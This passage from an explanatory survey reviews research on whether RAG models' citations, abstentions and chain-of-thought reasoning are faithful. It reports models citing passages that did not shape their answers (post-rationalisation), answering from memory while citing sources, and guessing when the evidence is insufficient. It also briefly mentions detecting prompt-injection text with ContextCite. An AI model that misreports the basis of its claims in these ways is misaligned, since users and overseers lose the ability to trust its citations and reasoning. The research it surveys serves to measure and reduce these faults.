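| Full reward | 0.619 | 0.977 | 0.647 | 0.972 |
| Reward without the support term | 0.635 | 0.117 | 0.638 | 0.031 |

Without the support term, Qwen's answers were slightly better than with the full reward, but its support score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe the resulting citations as "essentially random", though they still pointed to real cells and looked tidy. Llama's answers became slightly worse without the term. Compared with the results before training, in the first row, training without the support term clearly improved both models' answers but made their citations worse.

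The same checker provided both the reward and the final score, and no people checked the citations, so the scores near 0.97 may be inflated, as scores were when ChatGPT's answers were selected by their citation recall. The collapse is harder to explain by this overlap, because nothing in the reduced reward encouraged the models to score badly with the checker.

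## Did the model use the sources it cites?

A source can support a statement without having influenced it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved passage that says so. The user can't tell from the text whether the model took the answer from the passage or recalled it from its training and then attached a passage that agreed.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case post-rationalisation. The paper defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and as faithful if the source also causally influenced the statement. Post-rationalised citations can be correct, as in the Berlin example, or wrong, as when a model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

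A reader can still use a correct but post-rationalised citation to check the statement. The danger is that the answer doesn't depend on the source. If a hospital assistant recalls a drug dose from training and cites the current guideline, the citation supports the dose until the guideline changes. The assistant might then keep giving the old dose with a link to the new guideline.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

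Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained to answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They gave it real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and then did the following:

1. They recorded the model's answer and its citations.
2. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
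3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

For one question, about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited that passage alongside its two original sources.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages measure how often a planted phrase led the model to cite the altered passage, not how many of its ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's summary suggests the latter. They also exclude cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the second answer. Counting those as cases where the model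 did not cite the altered passage lowers the 57% figure to 39%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted no words, to measure how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. For their main test, which used retrieved but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

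The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the model had cited them, so without planting it cites them in 100% of cases. After planting, it cites them in 79–90% of cases if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, so this figure does not show that planting led the model to cite them. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same phrase, so their 55% does not have this problem.

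Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three search agents that other researchers had built from it. Those researchers trained the agents with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage for the planted claim:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
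| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not reduce the problem. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. None of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. The small models in *RSAT* also cited almost at random when their reward had no term for support. However, Khan and Bhuyan could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and they gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search. Training could still have a small benefit, or one that appears only during normal searching.

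The base model's rates of 2.9–14.8% are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two tests differ. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its list of citations, as it did for Carl Weathers.

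### What a moved citation shows

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the original passage was still there and still supported the answer.

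The test changed the citation without changing the answer. This shows that matching words can determine which source a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the first passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, since the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the altered one contained the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits. It is fairly plausible in the Joker case, because a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to answering the question. Wallat and colleagues tested whether altered passages alone were enough for the model to reproduce the original phrase. It did so in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% with its original sources.

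The innocent interpretation is much harder to apply to unrelated passages, as in the example of Carl Weathers and Nixon's speech. The results for these passages were lower, at 12% for Command R+ and 2–11% for the Qwen base model (depending on the dataset), but they are therefore clearer evidence of post-rationalisation.

A citation that doesn't change when a phrase is planted doesn't prove faithfulness either. The model could recall an answer from training and then choose a passage that supports it, and the planted phrase would not affect that choice.

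### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that control whether it adds a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether the model was more inclined to open a citation bracket after its answer or to end the sentence.

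Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs could restore or remove the citation, even though the question is identical in both. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as one that also appears in the document, and that this mark influences the later decision to cite. If so, the decision relies partly on a shallow match between names, which would help explain why a few planted words can move a citation.

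Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened by 20% the components that promote citations, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. The activations at the answer word were not among the most decisive, although one might expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. The researchers conclude that the process that adds a citation can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

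This conclusion is tentative. The study did not map the components that produce the answer, so it does not show how far the two processes overlap. The irrelevant documents were random facts of the same form, and most presumably contained neither the right name nor the right answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the model responds to the name alone. The study also covers only one fairly small model.

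### Removing sources to measure their influence

The planting test examines how a model chooses citations. Other methods ignore the model's own citations and measure which parts of the prompt affected a statement. ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Divide the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and record the probability that the model assigns to its original statement. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
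3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight in the linear model as its score.

The linear model predicts log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 while a weighted sum can take any value. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. This suits statements that depend on only a few sentences, as most do, and keeps the number of runs low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect. Deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

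The scores can help locate instructions hidden in a web page to hijack the model. In tests where such attacks succeeded, ContextCite ranked the malicious text first more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several weaknesses, one of which is that a linear model assumes the effects of sentences add up. This assumption fails when evidence is redundant. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the statement are 2 (a probability of 0.88) if either is present and −5 (0.007) if both are missing. The best linear fit, ignoring LASSO's penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 3.5. It predicts that deleting one sentence would lower the probability to 0.56, but the probability would stay at 0.88.

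The method can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may not credit the source of the birth year for the second sentence, because the first sentence stays in the response during the test and already supplies the year.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion to choose better citations. For each statement, they calculate two scores:

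- Probability drop = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the cited text)
- Probability hold = log p(statement | cited text alone) − log p(statement | full context)

The drop is the removal drop for the whole set of cited sentences, on a logarithmic scale. The hold is the sufficiency gap on the same scale with its sign reversed, so higher is better for both. When the two are added, the full-context term cancels out:

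log p(statement | cited text alone) − log p(statement | context without the cited text).

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.40 with the full context, 0.10 without the cited sentences and 0.36 with only those sentences. In natural logarithms, the drop is log(0.40 / 0.10), or 1.39, and the hold is log(0.36 / 0.40), or −0.11. Their sum is log(0.36 / 0.10), or 1.28.

SelfCite leaves the statement unchanged, samples ten possible sets of citations for it and keeps the set with the highest sum. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document:

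| How the citations were chosen | Recall | Precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original citations | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Longest citations | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 |
| Drop only | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 |
| Hold only | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Both | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 |

The combined score did best, and longer citations alone do not explain the gain. Selecting the longest citations raised recall but lowered precision. Under a stricter length limit, the combined score still reached an F1 of 66.4 with citations about as long as the originals.

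However, the judge, GPT-4o, scored whether the citations supported the answer, not whether the model had used them. The experiment therefore shows that citations which are necessary and sufficient for the model also tend to be better for a reader, but it does not provide independent evidence that they are more faithful. ContextCite had a much lower F1 of 49.2 on HotpotQA, with 256 deletion runs and a different version of the model, but for the same reason this does not show that it identified the wrong influences.

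### Changing a fact in the passages

A counterfactual edit tests more directly whether an answer depends on the retrieved text. Wallat and colleagues suggested altering the cited information but left the experiment for later work. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) carried out a version of it in *Cited but Unused*. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, and asked the question again.

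They attributed a claim to the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and to the model's memory (what it had learned in training) if the answer repeated the original number. They discarded cases in which the original number also appeared in the question and cases in which the answer contained neither number (19–24% of the total).

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave its release date as "June 29, 1967", which is false but faithful to the passages. When the passages gave 1952 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model answered 1977, which is correct, and cited three passages.

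The main experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen models, perhaps because larger models have memorized more facts. Size is not the only factor, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the similar-sized Qwen model. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. In these models, a citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

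These rates depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. At first, they changed the number in the body of each passage but not in its title. A model could then copy 2016 from a title like "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be answering from memory. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The size of the change also matters. In the main experiment, most false years were 18 to 40 years from the true one. The rate for Qwen 7B fell to 4.6% when the change was only two to five years and rose to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues say their test partly measures resistance to contrary evidence. They consider the smallest change the closest to a pure test of where a claim came from.

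In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number but also gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages. Without these answers, the share that came from the model's memory rises from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators checked 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict agreed with 83% of the labels. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it.

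Even a perfect edit shows only what the model does when its memory and the passages conflict. In ordinary use they usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer. If the model's answer changes to match an edited passage, that passage can determine the answer, but the model could still have produced the original answer without it.

### Can simpler tests find claims from memory?

A live system cannot edit its passages and answer every question twice without extra cost. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared ten simpler methods on the same claims, to see whether any could identify the ones from memory. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the averages across the six models were:

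| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Necessity | Change in the claim's probability when the cited text is removed | 0.59 |
| Sufficiency | Change in the claim's probability when only the cited text remains | 0.67 |
| Sentence-level contrast (ConSens) | Change across the whole sentence when all passages are removed | 0.70 |
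| Token-level contrast | Change at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.79 |

Entailment checking did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage passes the check. This explains ordinary citations well but fits the experiment less well. The edit had removed the true number from all the passages, so a careful checker should have detected that they contradicted the claim. For Qwen 7B, the checker instead gave claims from memory a higher average support score than claims from the passages (0.329 versus 0.214). So the result also reflects checkers failing to detect a changed number.

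Deletion tests have a different weakness. Removing a passage causes only a small drop whenever the model could get the same fact from memory or another passage, so a small drop doesn't show whether the claim came from that passage, another one or memory. This is probably why ContextCite scored 0.51 when the researchers ran it on Qwen 7B with 64 deletions per claim. ContextCite was designed to measure how much each source contributes, not whether a claim came from memory.

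The token-level contrast works better because it focuses on the part of the sentence in dispute. In "The first iPhone was released in 2007", most of the words are easy to predict once the sentence has begun, and averaging over them hides the model's uncertainty at "2007". The method compares that uncertainty with and without the passages. If the passages make little difference, the uncertainty was probably already low without them.

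But this mostly measures what the model has memorized rather than what it used. Qwen 7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. On those 220 claims alone, AUROC fell to 0.65. In a slightly different calculation, it also fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the method had to identify which number in the answer was suspicious.

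Flagging suspicious claims for users was not worthwhile either. Most claims came from the passages, so even a fairly good ranking produced many false alarms. At best, 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so a tool that flagged 100 claims would correct 45 misleading citations and cast doubt on 55 sound ones. If doubting a sound citation is as bad as trusting a misleading one, users are better off without the flags.

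Failing to flag a claim the model made from memory may be worse than a false alarm, which only leads someone to check a good citation. If it is *c* times as bad, flagging is worthwhile when more than 1 / (1 + *c*) of the flags are correct. With *c* = 3, the threshold is 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by no more than 7.4% for the others. A hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms about drug doses, but the benefit would depend on the model.

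These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The rising rate among the Qwen models suggests that larger models might rely on memory more often, but their greater tendency to detect and report conflicts might help users. Commercial developers often don't release the probabilities required for the token-level contrast, but anyone who controls the passages could run the editing test on a commercial model, because it requires only the model's answers.

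The test also covers only claims that contain a suitable number. About 70% of the ASQA answers had one, compared with only 16.5% of the answers to a set of questions that call for long explanations. If a doctor asks why a treatment is unsuitable, or a lawyer asks how a court reasoned, the answer may have no single number to replace.

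## Do models notice when retrieved passages are not enough?

A retrieved passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of someone asking which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, perhaps because of a typo in the address. This is relevant, but it doesn't identify the laboratory. Another passage states that the number comes from Room 404 at CERN, which is sufficient to answer the question. If a search returns only the first passage, a careful model should abstain by saying that it can't answer from the material it has.

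### What counts as sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the whole set of retrieved passages C as sufficient for a question Q if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. This is sufficiency for a reader, because it depends on what the passages contain and not on what the model does with them.

The test of support for individual statements checks whether the source backs a particular answer. A system can run the test for sufficient context before the model has written anything, because it only checks whether the passages offer some answer. False passages can pass either test, so the CERN passage is sufficient whether or not the story about Room 404 is true.

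A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent the links between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to infer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to infer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, unless the passages also include the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The reader must still know that no train runs from Texas to France, so the definition leaves some room for judgement. Passages that contradict each other count as insufficient.

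Human annotators labelled whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer each of 115 questions, without using the correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. Searching the passages for the correct answer matched 81%, and that method requires already knowing the answer.

### Models that answer anyway

Joren and colleagues then checked how five models from 2024 responded to these hand-labelled cases:

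| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
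| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages were insufficient, the models abstained at least half the time but still gave wrong answers to 15–40% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost never wrong when the passages were sufficient, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when they were insufficient. The insufficient group contains only about 50 questions, so a single answer changes its percentages by about two points.

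Insufficient passages may be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrong when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short. Those questions may be harder, so the passages probably don't explain the whole increase.

A system that refused to answer whenever a checker labelled the passages insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, with automatic labels, the leading models were right in 35–62% of the cases labelled insufficient. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and some were labelling errors. In others, the model combined a fact from the passages with one it remembered. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*.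 The passages name the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that remembers the sitcom can answer.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should abstain. Among the questions that the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. Google has since built a similar check into a commercial search system. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes the system as searching repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers.

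Training a model to abstain was less successful. Mistral 7B abstained on 11.8% of questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several steps. The researchers then trained it on 2,000 examples, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient passages. Afterwards it abstained on only 2.2%.

### What a model can answer with no passages at all

Those correct answers from insufficient passages show why a tester also needs to ask each question with no passages. Otherwise, the tester credits the passages with what the model already knew. The passages improved Mistral's accuracy more on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, even though its accuracy with passages was higher on HotpotQA. They raised it from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue, about 22 percentage points, and from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA, about 15 points.

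The baseline also helps to interpret a failure to abstain. A model that answers correctly both with insufficient passages and with none probably remembered the answer. It may have ignored an instruction to use only the passages, but it did not make the answer up. Memory doesn't explain every correct answer given with insufficient passages, though. Joren and colleagues still found many after excluding the questions that a model could answer unaided.

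### The same question with and without the key fact

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called PFaithBench, which contains 3,344 pairs in which the same question comes with two nearly identical sets of passages. One set supports an answer. In the other, the researchers replaced, removed or blurred the key information. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to say "I don't know". Using the same question for both sets rules out the possibility that a difference in the model's responses comes from the questions, which a comparison between separate groups of questions would leave open.

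A model can fail by answering when the key information is missing, or by abstaining when it is present. The strictest score requires a correct answer to the first version *and* an abstention on the second. Some of the average results were:

| Model | Answered without the key information | Abstained despite having it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
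| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 models they tested lean strongly towards answering, though the averages in their results give 34. The 39 include 12 models that they counted twice, once with written reasoning on and once with it off. Reasoning made unsupported answers more common in 10 of these 12, often by a wide margin. Qwen3.5 was an exception to this pattern. With reasoning, it had the best strict score, but it still failed on more than a third of the pairs.

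The paper suggests that training is partly responsible. Reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers and scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Models also answer from memory. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer after the researchers had removed it from the passages, and in most families the larger models did so more often. All the models have public weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the leading commercial systems would perform.

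### How testers create the gap

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that how researchers construct examples with insufficient passages determines what a model can learn from them. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-step questions with sufficient passages and single-step questions with insufficient ones. The model then answered 63% of multi-step questions whose passages lacked the key fact, and abstained on 62% of single-step questions whose passages contained it. When the researchers instead paired multi-step questions with insufficient passages and single-step questions with sufficient ones, the model abstained on 96% of the multi-step questions it should have answered and answered 83% of the single-step questions it should have declined. It had apparently learned to base its decision mostly on the type of question rather than on whether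 the passages were sufficient.

Training on both versions of each question raised the strict score from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-step questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-step ones. But the training and test pairs came from the same editing process, so the model may have learned to spot edited text as well as missing facts.

### Passages that cover part of the question

Evidence varies more than the labels "sufficient" and "insufficient" show. *SURE-RAG* (2026) divides insufficient evidence into three kinds. "Partial" evidence lacks at least one required fact, and "irrelevant" evidence contains only distractions. "Hard-insufficient" evidence is on topic and may share many words with the question but lacks the relation that would answer it. The passage about 404 errors is an example. Hantian Zhang and Wentai Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) has five grades, including one for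 partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that Zhang and Wu found models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

Partial evidence can make a model confident well before an answer is possible. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) revealed the facts for a question one at a time. On questions that required a chain of three facts, the model's confidence was already 0.71 after two, although it succeeded only 6% of the time. Its confidence rose with every added paragraph, whether or not the paragraph made the question answerable. A version trained on many different states of evidence had a confidence of 0.16 after two facts.

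Sometimes the passages fully answer one part of a question but contain nothing about another. Mohammadi ran a pilot with questions in three parts. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts. This gave 30 cases, and Mohammadi ran each five times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

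When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts it did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

This result looks much better than the one on PFaithBench, where the same Llama model had a similar instruction and still answered 49% of the questions it should have declined. The gap may arise because PFaithBench is harder. It removes a detail from passages that otherwise fit the question, whereas the pilot's material leaves out a whole topic. Many PFaithBench questions also concern encyclopedic facts that a model may have memorised. The pilot has only 30 cases by a single author, so it is weaker evidence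 that the instruction is enough than that it matters.

Even with the instruction, the models sometimes overstated the material, for example by turning "Most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". A user would have trouble noticing this because most of the answer does come from the source. AI judges also have trouble. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an unsupported addition in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17%. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with Sonnet on 22 of them.

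### Earlier warnings from fact-checking and multi-step questions

Researchers had found the same weakness in much smaller models. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) took claims that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all judged correctly and deleted part of the evidence, either whole sentences or phrases that could be removed without making a sentence ungrammatical. Human annotators then decided whether the remaining evidence was enough to check the claim.

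The three models were much more reliable when they agreed that the remaining evidence was insufficient than when they agreed that it was enough. Annotators confirmed the gap in 972 of the 1,000 cases that all three models judged insufficient, but they also found gaps in 430 of the 1,000 cases that all three judged sufficient. The 430 cases don't give an overall failure rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the models agreed that the evidence was enough, agreed that it wasn't, and disagreed.

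The type of missing information also mattered. Models detected a missing date 63% of the time, but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. For example, evidence that Richard Rutowski revised a screenplay doesn't fully support the claim that he "heavily revised" it. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on world knowledge from their training or on patterns in the wording of claims. Earlier research had shown that models trained on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset included in ERASER, could judge claims without any evidence. Showing a model the claim alone is therefore the fact-checking equivalent of asking it a question with no passages.

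Later systems still struggled with claims that had too little evidence or conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims labelled as having either problem.

Multi-step questions raise a different problem, because a model may not need every fact marked as required. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director and another gives her birthplace. If no other passage mentions a birthplace, a model can answer correctly without working out who directed the film.

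Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning and test for it as follows:

1. Split the required facts into two groups.
2. Run the model once without the first group and once without the second.
3. Combine the two outputs by a simple rule that uses the model's score for each answer.

If the combined output is correct, the model did not need to connect the two groups, since it never saw them together. Models could often succeed this way in the test. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model made the connection, though the test cannot show that a model ignored it when both groups were present. This also complicates the multi-step results on PFaithBench, where the researchers made passages insufficient by replacing one key fact. If they replaced the director's name, the passages would still contain the birthplace.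 A model that answered would be skipping a step that a careful reader needs, which is a different error from inventing a birthplace.

### Why there may be no single necessary passage

A "required" passage may also be dispensable because other evidence supports the same claim, as with the Joan Crawford claim, which two separate FEVER sentences each support. These alternative sets of evidence can differ in size. Suppose passage A is enough to verify a claim, and so are passages B and C together. If A is removed, the model should still give a verdict based on B and C. A benchmark that lists only A as evidence would wrongly mark that verdict as a failure to notice missing evidence. Atanasova and colleagues avoided this by asking people to judge the remaining text. In 83 of their 3,000 cases, the evidence was still sufficient because the remaining text repeated the deleted information.

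*EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, does not require a model to abstain when a source is missing if the other sources are enough. It also distinguishes the minimum set of evidence that makes a question answerable from the larger set of sources that a model may cite.

How much alternative evidence is known depends on how hard people have looked for it. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition based on the dataset, reports that annotators had to trade completeness for speed. The organisers therefore had people check new evidence that the competing systems retrieved, and used it to extend the test set's evidence. A passage that had seemed necessary could turn out to be redundant, even though neither the claim nor Wikipedia had changed.

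*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* treats the retrieved passages as sufficient if they contain at least one of the complete sets that annotators marked. Whether a passage is necessary then depends on what else the system retrieved. For example, a reader could do without any one of A, B and C if the system found all three, but would need both B and C if it found only those two.

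## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning steps?

Unlike a retrieved passage, a chain of thought comes from the model itself, and each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A step can therefore affect the answer directly or through later steps. A tester who removes a step must decide what to do with later sentences that repeat its result, and whether to let the model reason further before it answers. These choices greatly affect the test's results.

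### Early tests on whole chains

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with a model's reasoning in four ways:

- Truncation: cut the chain after each sentence and make the model answer at once.
- Added mistakes: put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Filler: replace the whole chain with dots.
- Paraphrase: reword the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.

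In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning but left the question unchanged. The model used the wrong figure and calculated 6%, which was not an answer option, and chose 4.67%.

The model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other set except algebra.

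Filler did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computation. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. In seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model could already answer more questions without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers, so their tests could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm faithfulness.

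Researchers still use these tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to reasoning in different languages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes a version that replaces the entire chain with "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the whole chain is necessary for the model, but not whether individual steps are.

### Pearl's probabilities applied to steps

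Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt Pearl's probabilities of causation to written reasoning. In their definitions, sufficiency belongs to a whole chain and necessity to a single step:

- Sufficiency of a chain: the probability that using it would make the answer correct, given that the answer was wrong without it.
- Necessity of a step: the probability that the answer would be wrong if an incorrect step replaced it and the model rewrote the later steps, given that the original answer was correct.

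If the original chain always leads to the correct answer, the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient simplifies to

1 − P(correct answer with the altered chain).

To estimate this, the researchers generate several altered chains and have a model judge whether each is valid. If three out of ten are valid, the step scores 0.7. They then delete steps that score below a chosen threshold.

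One of their example questions asks for 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose a chain begins by squaring 99 to get 9,801, then adds 99 and 1. If a tester blocks the first step, the model may rewrite the sum as 99 × 100 + 1 and still reach 9,901. The squaring step then counts as unnecessary, although every later step in the original chain used its result. The score measures whether the model had another route to the answer, not whether it used the squaring step.

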